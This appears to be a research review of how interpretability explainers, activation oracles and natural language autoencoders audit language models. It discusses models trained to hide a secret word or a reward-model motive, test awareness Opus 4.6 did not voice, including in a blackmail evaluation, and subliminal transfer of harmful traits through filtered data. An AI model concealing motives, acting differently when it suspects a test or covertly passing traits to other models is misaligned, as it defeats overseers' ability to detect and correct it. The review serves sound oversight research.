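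Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that a planted secret word may not behave like a naturally occurring hidden goal or a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). They studied one base model, five words and one way of fine-tuning, and they haven't identified the exact computation that suppresses the word. Their check with the two-word subject was small.

### Why an oracle might stop reporting a word

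The set-up doesn't support the conclusion that a copy of a secretive model inherits its secrecy. The main text describes each oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the subject, but every oracle in the appendix is an adapter on the original Qwen3-8B, and only the source of the training activations differs. The leaf oracle therefore never contained the weights trained to avoid "leaf". It also had no training examples that rewarded concealment, since all the oracles trained on the same data. The subject's activations alone can't explain why the leaf oracle failed to name the word, because the base oracle received the same activations and usually named it.

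One hypothesis is that the oracle learned to treat the secret word as uninformative. Suppose an activation from the leaf subject is u + d, where u depends on the text and d is a shift that fine-tuning added to every activation. An untrained oracle that associates d with "leaf" would make "leaf" more likely in all its answers, even though few correct answers contain the word. If it gave "leaf" a probability of 5% at every step, this would add about −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats per token to its loss. Training would remove this extra loss by teaching the oracle to ignore d, but not the corresponding shift for "moon", which never appeared in its training.

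Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Probes on the subjects' activations identified the secret word with at least 98% accuracy in every situation, even on unrelated questions, so fine-tuning left a trace almost everywhere. (Bersia and Gaintseva point out that these probes may partly detect the individual subject rather than the word.) The blind spot was also weaker when half of the subject's fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. On the two-word subject's hints, the leaf oracle trained on such a subject gave "leaf" 0.043, compared with 0.011 for the one whose subject had trained only on the secret-word task. A weaker trace would interfere less with an oracle's training, so training would push the oracle less towards ignoring it. Chat data could have weakened the effect for other reasons, though.

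Researchers could test this directly without the secretive model. They could train an oracle on activations from the unmodified Qwen3-8B, with a fixed "leaf" vector added to all of them. If the oracle then failed to report "leaf" in new cases, the constant signal alone would be enough to cause the blind spot. They could also train one oracle on a mixture of many subject models, so that no secret word was always present. The hypothesis predicts that this oracle would recover the words much better.

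If the hypothesis is right, the problem goes beyond deliberate secrets. An oracle trained in the standard way is always an own oracle for the model that supplied its activations. It might learn to ignore any trait present in all those activations, such as a political slant or a habit of flattery, because the trait never helps it tell one answer from another. Training the oracle on a version of the model from before the trait appeared would avoid this, but there may be no such version if the trait came from pretraining.

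### An audit that found a hidden motive

Anthropic's NLA audit suggests the opposite. Its subject was a model organism, a model that researchers had deliberately given a known fault. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that grade answers during training. One was a liking for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the subject to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

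Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from copies of this subject model, but the text they trained it on contained none of the invented documents. As training went on, the explanations mentioned reward-model biases more often, and sometimes named the Oxford study, even for prompts unrelated to any of the quirks. The rise was uneven, with an unexplained spike about halfway through training.

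They then had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the subject. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know the paper that introduced this model organism. The agent could question the subject and, depending on the condition, use the NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the subject knew about the reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

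Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until Opus matched their judgements, then used the same instructions for every run. Because the instructions were adjusted to fit those 22 reports, the match doesn't show how often Opus would agree with the researchers on new ones. The researchers also added a clause that gave credit for evidence from the subject's internals, because an earlier version of the grader had undervalued it. The change seems fair, but it favours tools such as the NLA.

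Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Auditors without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Most audits with the NLA still failed, and Anthropic cautions that this is a toy model of misalignment. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect quirks they had already found, such as the chocolate one, to the motive, and didn't help them find many more quirks.

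The NLA plausibly succeeded because its verbalizer started as a copy of the subject model. In earlier work on the same model organism, an SAE helped auditors only if its training data included the invented documents. The new SAE, which was trained on generic text as the NLA was, didn't reliably help either. It had features for individual quirks but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. The NLA didn't need to see the documents because its verbalizer's starting weights had already learned from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLA training as drawing out knowledge that the subject already had.

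But a verbalizer that knows about the Oxford study could also mention it without finding it in the activation, much as oracles sometimes answer from their own training. One result suggests the activations mattered. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the subject model often mentioned specific quirks but never reward models. The NLA that succeeded used a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. If the verbalizer had only been repeating what it knew, the layer should have mattered less. A more direct check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned the study.

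Every model in the audit was a Claude model, but only the subject and the NLA built from it had learned the motive. The result is therefore evidence about one explainer built from the model it explains, and it doesn't show what would happen if the auditor and grader had learned the motive too.

### Whether a copy would be honest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test without mentioning it. They argue that asking the model directly relies on it answering honestly. The verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation fully enough to rebuild it, so it may report something honestly even if the subject model would have lied about it.

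In support, they found that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's explanations showed signs of test awareness on more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10 evaluations, Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. The rate rose when they pushed the model's activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed the activations away from it. More realistic prompts never raised the rate. These results suggest that the explanations respond to something in the model, although nobody can directly observe whether the model took a prompt for a test.

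In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations for the tokens around those statements failed to mention this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the relation between the two measures to future work.

The reward also doesn't encourage the verbalizer to mention something that is always present. If a motive added the same vector d to every activation, the reconstructor could learn to add d to its output whatever the explanation said. Mentioning the motive would use up words without improving the reconstruction, like the sentence about Carthage in the false-start experiments. This problem probably didn't affect the reward-model motive. About 95% of the NLA's training data resembled ordinary pretraining text, in which the motive would rarely have been active, and the explanations mentioned it most often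 at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. This is an inference from the objective, and the audit didn't test it.

Some information may be impossible for any copy to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. An honest verbalizer with the same limitation would leave the trigger out without concealing anything.

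### Whose knowledge an explanation contains

An auditor needs to know whether a true statement came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. This is hardest to settle when the two models share their weights. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines what an activation h can settle as

A(h) = ⋂ {claims true of π′ : π′ produces h},

where each π′ is a possible run of the subject, with its weights, input and computation. A claim belongs to A(h) only if it holds in every run that could have produced h.

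Suppose an activation encodes "a large Australian city" but not which one. It then supports the claim that the text is about an Australian city, but not that it is about Sydney. A verbalizer that writes "Sydney" has filled in the city from its own knowledge. If the verbalizer is a copy of the subject, its guess will often match the subject's default, so it will probably be better than an unrelated model's. But the explanation will look just as confident if the text was about Perth.

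Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Denamganaï used the NLA's reconstructor to compare statements about an activation, reasoning that a human monitor, who can't see the activation, could hardly do better. The explanation of the right activation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when another model changed one claim in the explanation, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval is 47.1% to 72.8%, so this result is compatible with chance.

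The 60.2% depends on the assumption that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that few claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, apparently the same one, had support in the text. If "trademark" was already wrong, we shouldn't expect it to beat "copyright". So some of the failure may come from false explanations rather than the reconstructor's inability to tell true claims from false ones. Either way, a monitor couldn't rely on the details of the explanations.

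Denamganaï states that the verbalizer and the model it monitors share priors because both come from the same base model, and that the experiments don't separate the two. All the claims in the test concern the conversation, so a monitor that only read the transcript might do well. Testing claims about a hidden motive, which the transcript doesn't settle, would require knowing the motive in advance.

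Shared pretraining also limits a check for private codes, meaning wording that only the NLA's two halves can decode. Denamganaï had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which took no part in the NLA's training, reword the explanations. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the explanation of a different activation, so the NLA doesn't seem to depend on such a code. But Denamganaï acknowledges that the rewriter shares its pretraining with the NLA. The check could miss a convention that the rewriter and both halves of the NLA learned in pretraining.

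### Signals that pass only between relatives

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that such inherited conventions can exist. The researchers gave a teacher model a love of owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. With GPT-4.1 nano, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 60% of answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In a similar experiment, a teacher with broadly harmful behaviour passed some of it to a student through numbers alone, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

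The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights. Putting the numbers in a copy's prompt, without fine-tuning it, didn't pass on the preference. So the numbers didn't contain a message about owls that any careful reader could find.

A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why ancestry matters. Let teacher and student start with the same weights, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in those weights. If fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, its outputs change by about JΔ. A small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's then moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

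Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

Training therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever inputs are used. If the two models had different starting weights, the difference between their outputs would include much more than JΔ, and the argument would fail.

An auditor who fine-tunes a copy on text written by the subject could therefore give the copy the trait under investigation, even after filtering out every visible mention of it. An explainer with a different ancestor would probably be safer to train on that text. Shared ancestry may also let an NLA's reconstructor learn from patterns in the verbalizer's text that outsiders can't use, as the false-start researchers suspected. But subliminal learning doesn't explain the secret-word result. Those oracles took the subject's activations as input and never learned to imitate its outputs, and they became worse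 at naming the secret word instead of acquiring the subject's preference for it.

### When descent helps and when it hides

An explainer can get two things from the subject: its starting weights and its training activations. The experiments cover only some combinations.

| | Training activations from the original model | Training activations from the model with the secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting weights from the original model** | Base oracle: named the word 94% of the time | Own oracle: named the word 35% of the time |
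| **Starting weights from the model with the secret** | Not tested | Anthropic's NLA: led to the motive in 12–15% of audits |

The percentages in the two rows aren't comparable, because the tools, subjects and tasks all differ. But the top row shows that the blind spot in the secret-word experiment came from the activations, so the experiment isn't evidence that an explainer inherits a habit of hiding through its weights. The bottom row shows that an explainer that starts with the weights of a model trained to conceal a motive can still sometimes reveal that motive. It doesn't show whether an NLA built from ordinary Haiku 3.5 would have done better or worse. That comparison looks feasible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully.

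Inheriting the subject's weights probably helps an explainer most when the secret depends on rare knowledge. Any language model has learned the word "leaf", so the oracle built from the subject gained nothing useful from sharing its weights. Hardly any model has learned about a fictional study of reward models, and the verbalizer had that knowledge only because it inherited it from the subject.

The documents also described the preferences as "biases", so the subject had learned to classify its own behaviour as a fault, and the copy could use the same description. A copy of a model that treats its fault as normal would not inherit such a label and might describe a popular myth as a fact, like the explainer in the earlier invented example. Neither experiment included a fault of this kind.

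An explainer's training activations may affect its blind spots as much as its starting weights do. If a secret is present in every training activation, training can teach an oracle to ignore it and doesn't reward an NLA for mentioning it. A secret that appears only in certain situations helps to tell activations apart, so training can reward an explainer for describing it. To test this, researchers could plant a constant secret in one subject and an intermittent one in another, and build explainers for each using all four combinations in the table. If explainers missed the constant secret only when they were trained on that subject's activations, whatever their starting weights, the blind spot would come from training rather than from those weights.

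## Why explainers similar to the subject are often more accurate

Most explanation work concerns ordinary features rather than planted secrets, and the evidence suggests that explainers similar to the subject explain ordinary features more accurately. Li and colleagues make the strongest case for this in a paper first published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026. Their "privileged access" hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. If so, an auditor who picks an unrelated explainer for its independence loses accuracy on most features.

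### Llama explained by itself and by others

The subject was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues took SAE features from it, along with their labels on Neuronpedia, a public database, and fine-tuned several explainers to write the labels. Each explainer received a question such as "What does this feature mean at layer 12?", with the feature's direction inserted as if it were a word. It received no example texts, so it had to infer the meaning from the direction.

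The explainers were Llama-3.1-8B itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, its chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B explainers used a projection, a matrix that converts the subject's vectors into the explainer's format. The projection normally started with random numbers and was trained along with the explainer. A second version of the 70B explainer started with a projection fitted on ordinary web text to bring the subject's converted activations as close as possible to the 70B model's own activations on the same words.

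They tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge how well each description matched the Neuronpedia label. They also tested full activations, which combine many features and which the explainers had never seen in training. These have no reference labels, so the researchers scored the descriptions by simulation, as in OpenAI's original procedure. All scores are out of 100:

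| Explainer | Left-out features, match with label | Left-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
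| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Qwen3-8B scored only 6 points below the subject on left-out features, but less than half as much as the subject on full activations. On full activations, copying the label of the most similar training feature, which needs no explainer, beat both Qwen3-8B and the 70B model. So did the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, although its figure is the best of five attempts with the vector inserted at different strengths. The outside explainers had apparently learned to label SAE features without learning to read Llama's activations more generally, which an auditor would have missed by testing them only on more SAE features.

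The explainer more similar to the subject also needed less training data. With 1,024 training features per layer, less than 1% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test. Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

Models closely related to the subject also have this advantage. Llama-3-8B was within a point of Llama-3.1-8B on every test. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, as the subject, the chat version of Gemma matched 57.1% of the label content on the judge's scale, compared with 43.5% for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Skill at following instructions evidently helped more than being the same model as the subject.

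### Translation and matching concepts

Similarity could help because the explainer can use the subject's vectors without translation. Two networks trained separately may both have a direction for legal terms, but the numbers that make up that direction will differ. Similarity could also help because the explainer already has the concepts that the subject uses. An explainer with no concept of a legal term couldn't name the direction even with a perfect translation.

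The two versions of the 70B explainer show that translation accounts for much of the gap. On full activations, the version with a random projection scored 37.1 points lower than the subject, and pre-training the projection recovered 21.2 of those points (57%). On left-out features, pre-training recovered 83% of the gap when the judge did the scoring and all of it when the simulator did.

The remaining gap may also come mostly from translating activations between models. Llama-3.1-70B had the same kind of training as the subject and is more capable, so it probably lacks few of the subject's concepts. But even after pre-training, the projected activations matched poorly. On a measure of overlap between activations for the same words, the 70B model scored 21%, compared with 97% for Llama-3-8B and 85% for the chat version.

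Explainers whose activations overlapped more with the subject's generally wrote better descriptions, but this link is weaker evidence about concepts than it appears. Qwen3-8B's overlap was 0.1%, apparently measured without translating between the two models' coordinates. If one network stored a concept as (1, 0) and another stored it as (0, 1), their overlap would be zero. The measure therefore compares coordinates and can't show whether two models have the same concepts. The link also rests on only a few models, most of them Llamas.

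Two further experiments show that similarity can help even when translation isn't the problem. In activation patching, the researchers ran the subject on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In input ablation, the subject answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict the answer without the hint. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right:

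| Subject | Task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation patching | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Input ablation | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Input ablation | 63.8 | 56.7 |

In input ablation, the explainer reads the question and the hint as text, so it has no vectors to translate. A copy of the subject probably does better because it tends to give the same answers. The patching results also suggest this. When Li and colleagues trained the self-explainers without the replacement activation, accuracy fell only to 59.9% for Qwen3-8B and 45.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, still higher than the other model's accuracy with the activation.

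Closeness wasn't enough without training, since the untrained Qwen3-8B got only 8.9% of its own input ablations right.

### What the scores leave untested

An average over ordinary features is a poor measure of rare faults. If an explainer shared the subject's misconceptions about 50 of the 1,550 left-out features and scored 0 on them instead of its usual 76.2, its average would fall by about 2.5 points, and it would still beat Qwen3-8B.

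Language models also produce the reference labels, the judge's scores and the simulator's predictions. Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so an error common to those labels could affect both the training and the test. When they examined 100 descriptions the judge had scored 0, they attributed about 44 of the scores to poor reference labels and 11 to mistakes by the judge. About 27 were clear errors by the explainer, and the rest concerned features that fire too rarely to describe well. By the simulator's scores, the subject's own descriptions (45.1) even beat the labels it had learned from (43.3).

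This noise probably doesn't explain the advantage of similar explainers, because every explainer had the same labels, judge and simulator. But because of it, "accurate" here partly means "in agreement with other language models".

The subject had not been trained to conceal any of these features. In the secret-word experiment, Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a secretive model's activations made the oracle worse at naming that model's word. An explainer similar to its subject could therefore be more accurate than dissimilar explainers on almost every feature but less accurate on the one an auditor is looking for. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

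### One decoder for many subjects

If translation causes most of the outsiders' difficulty, a better translator should help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests this with one shared explainer, Qwen3-4B, and a separate adapter for each subject and layer. The adapter turns an activation into a sequence of vectors that take the place of words in Qwen's input. The first stage of training keeps Qwen fixed and trains the adapter so that Qwen can reproduce the text the subject was given. The second trains the adapter and a small set of added weights in Qwen together on about 951,000 questions and answers about such texts.

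The table shows how well different explainers answered questions from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer, and higher is better.

| Explainer | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, same method | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained as an activation oracle | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, with only a new adapter | 0.346 |
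| Qwen3-14B | 0.388 |

With this much training for the translator, Qwen3-4B was nearly as good as Llama, and Qwen3-14B was slightly better. In the row with only a new adapter, Qwen had first learned to answer questions from its own activations. The researchers then fitted an adapter for Llama without changing Qwen again, and much of the skill carried over. Across several subjects, models usually explained themselves better than Qwen3-4B explained them, but the differences were small and often uncertain.

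Without the activations, Qwen did much worse on questions about specific facts, so it wasn't just relying on general knowledge. But all the questions were about the text the subject had read, in passages of at most 64 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that an explainer can recover text from the activations of a model from another family, which is the "text inversion" that undermined some earlier claims for activation oracles. It doesn't show that such an explainer can report a motive or false belief that the text doesn't contain.

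Capability and closeness can also pull in different directions. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Google's Gemma 3 27B to describe its own SAE features, then used a simple adapter to give it features from smaller Gemma 3 models. They compared its descriptions with those of the small models, which had each trained on 24,000 of their own labelled features. The score is the percentage of descriptions that a judge considered consistent with Neuronpedia's:

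| Subject | Explained by itself | Explained by the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6 | 32.8 |

The larger model matched or slightly beat a weak self-explainer but did worse than a stronger one. It was not trained on the small models' labels, so some training on them might have closed the gap. All three models are from the same family and split text into the same tokens, which makes translation easier than it would be for an explainer from another developer.

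Simple translation hardly works for some pairs of models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) fitted linear maps from several models to Llama-3.2-3B and tested how often the closest of 4,096 candidates to a translated activation was the activation for the same text. Each model's success rate was either at least 90% or at most 5%. Qwen3-4B was in the high group, so the poor result for Qwen3-8B in Li and colleagues' experiment probably understates what a Qwen explainer could do with a pre-trained projection.

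Translators must also match layers between the two models. Meng and colleagues paired layers at similar relative depths, while *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses training to set how much each layer of one model contributes to each layer of the other.

### What translation can remove

Good translation on ordinary text may still lose whatever is peculiar to the subject. Meng and colleagues' adapter learns a matrix W and an offset b that minimise the average of

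‖Wx + b − y‖²,

where x is the subject's activation and y is the explainer's activation on the same text. The offset can be ignored here.

Suppose x = s + c·d. The vector s is the part that both models share, d is a direction for something that only the subject has learned, and c is how strongly it is active. Suppose also that s never points along d, that the explainer's activation is y = Bs for some matrix B, and that c averages zero and is unrelated to s. The expected error is then

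E‖(W − B)s‖² + E[c²] · ‖Wd‖².

The error is lowest when Wd = 0, so the adapter learns to delete the direction d. If the subject's peculiarity never appears in the training text, the right-hand term is zero and the adapter doesn't learn what to do with d. Either way, the explainer gets no useful signal about the peculiarity.

Real activations won't separate this neatly, and a peculiarity correlated with shared features might partly survive. But any translator that learns by matching another model's activations could lose such peculiarities. Kim, Mun and Han's system connects new models to a space shared by four others, and it trains each new model partly to match the average of those four. Another part of the training rewards keeping enough information to rebuild the new model's own activations. This helps preserve its peculiarities, but a tool built on the other models may still be unable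 to interpret them.

The adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* don't face the same pressure, because they learn to recover text instead of matching activations. This training doesn't push them to delete a hidden motive, but it also does little to preserve one that doesn't help recover the text. To measure how much is lost, researchers could plant a motive in a subject model, train a probe to detect it in the model's activations, and check whether a new probe could still detect it after translation.

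### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outside auditors often can't get a commercial model's activations. They can instead study an open model and assume the findings apply to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested when this assumption is reasonable, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The three closed models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are no longer recent.

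In the main experiment, each model answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers measured how strongly it favoured one answer:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change, Δℓ, which shows how much the model's answer depended on that sentence. For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's values that the other's accounted for. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effect of removing sentences. When they removed single words instead, the median r² for the effect of removal fell to 0.168. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text.

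Part of this contrast comes from both models knowing the right answer. The two medians were 0.498 and 0.428 for questions whose correct answer was yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 for those whose answer was no. When both models were right, they agreed more about which sentences mattered than about how strongly to favour the answer. Their agreement on sentences was far above the 0.175 expected from shuffled data, but well below the 0.913 or more that measurement noise would allow.

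For the open models, the researchers could also look inside. If Δz is the change in the last layer's activation and v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no", then

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v).

Removing a sentence changed the activations of two models by similar amounts (a median r² of 0.843), but whether the change pointed towards "yes" or "no" matched much less (0.201). Their attention patterns, which show which words a model draws on, were even more similar (0.904) but accounted for almost none of the effect of removing sentences. An auditor who saw matching attention patterns in two models could wrongly conclude that the models reached their answers in the same way.

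*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that different reasoning models largely agreed on which steps of an argument were important, but a probe that detected importance in one model's activations was less accurate on activations translated from another. The lower accuracy could mean that the models represent importance differently, or only that the linear translation was imperfect.

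A stand-in can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for guessing. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. The strength of the sentence's support for Qwen's answer helped show when Qwen's pick was likely to be right, and an auditor can measure it without access to GPT-4o. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help.

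Related models were again the closest stand-ins. The effects of removing sentences were most strongly correlated between Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, with an r² of 0.826. The models most similar to a closed model usually belong to its developer, so the developer can build the most accurate explainer, while an outside auditor has to use a less similar model. The auditor can still measure how similar the two models are if the closed model's answer probabilities are available. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those probabilities weren't available.

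## Using explainers from different developers and model families

An auditor who already has an accurate explainer might add a second one to catch what the first misses. The second can be considerably worse overall and still be worth having if it tends to succeed where the first fails. A model from another developer is the obvious choice, but the two may still fail on the same cases. When software engineers in the 1980s had separate people write the same program, the programs failed together far more often than expected.

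### A near-copy or a weaker outsider

Suppose the main explainer misses 10% of faults. The auditor follows up any fault that either explainer reports, so only the faults that both miss get through. Applying the joint miss formula to several possible partners gives:

| Second explainer | Its own miss rate | Error correlation with main explainer | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 10% | 0.67 | 7.0% |
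| Weaker, independent | 25% | 0 | 2.5% |
| Weaker, slightly correlated | 25% | 0.07 | 3.4% |
| Weaker, moderately correlated | 25% | 0.35 | 7.0% |

The near-copy catches 30% of the faults that the main explainer misses, while the weaker independent explainer catches 75%. The weaker explainer remains the better partner until the correlation between its errors and the main explainer's reaches about 0.35.

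Whether a real outsider falls below that line is uncertain. The 0.07 in the table is the correlation between leading commercial judges and open-weight ones on RewardBench. On MMLU-Pro, Josef Chen found an average correlation of 0.38 between models from different families. At that correlation, the weaker partner would leave 7.4% of faults undetected, slightly more than the near-copy. But he found a correlation of only 0.40 between models from the same family, well below the 0.67 assumed for the near-copy. On these figures, an equally accurate partner would leave 4.6% of faults undetected if it came from the same family and 4.4% if it came from another, so changing the family alone would barely help. An auditor shouldn't give up much accuracy to use an outsider without first measuring whether its errors differ.

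Some pipelines average several scores for the same label instead of following up each report. If n scorers have errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. Five scorers with ρ = 2/3 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more can never raise this above 1/ρ = 1.5. With ρ = 0.42, the RewardBench figure for leading judges from different providers, five are worth about 1.9. The formula covers only errors that vary from label to label. If all five scorers overrate every label by 0.1, so does their average, and ρ gives no hint of it.

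### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent.

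Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

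Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults. All of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The shared faults were also more obscure than the others. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson suggest that common faults may be the ones that survive debugging because they reflect typical human misconceptions. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described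 it inaccurately.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on input x. For two programs chosen at random and an input chosen at random,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

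The failures are independent only if Var(θ) is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to explainers. Suppose one feature in ten is hard, and 64% of all the explainers that could be built would mislabel it, while only 4% would mislabel each of the others. The average error rate is 10%. Two explainers chosen at random would both be wrong on 4.2% of features, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.36, close to what Josef Chen measured. This happens without shared data or ancestry, so a correlation between two companies' models doesn't prove that one influenced the other.

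Voting can increase errors on the hard features. If explainers with these same error rates vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a feature concerns deception, one explainer is wrong on 64% of the hard features, a majority of three on 70%, and a majority of five on 75%. Voting almost eliminates errors on the easy features, so the overall error rate still falls from 10% to about 7.5% with three explainers, but it stays there with five.

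### The same experiment with language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. The other 21 failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with two or more failing on 429 tests instead of the expected 115 or so.

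Programs from different agent systems often failed exactly the same tests. This happened in 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, compared with 34 of 52 such pairs from the same system. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

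Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming is useful. When they took majority votes in every possible trio of programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But much of the drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst trios, which made up at least 1% of the total, each failed 419 tests, so voting removed the unusual errors and left the common ones.

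The programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests had no failures, so using only Codex would have worked better than mixing the systems. But nobody could have known this without a reference program to compare against, and explainers rarely have such a reference.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. They discarded any solutions that failed three basic tests and took majority votes among the rest. Groups of five solutions from at least two models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if errors were independent, compared with 24% for groups of five from a single model. Varying the prompt made little difference.

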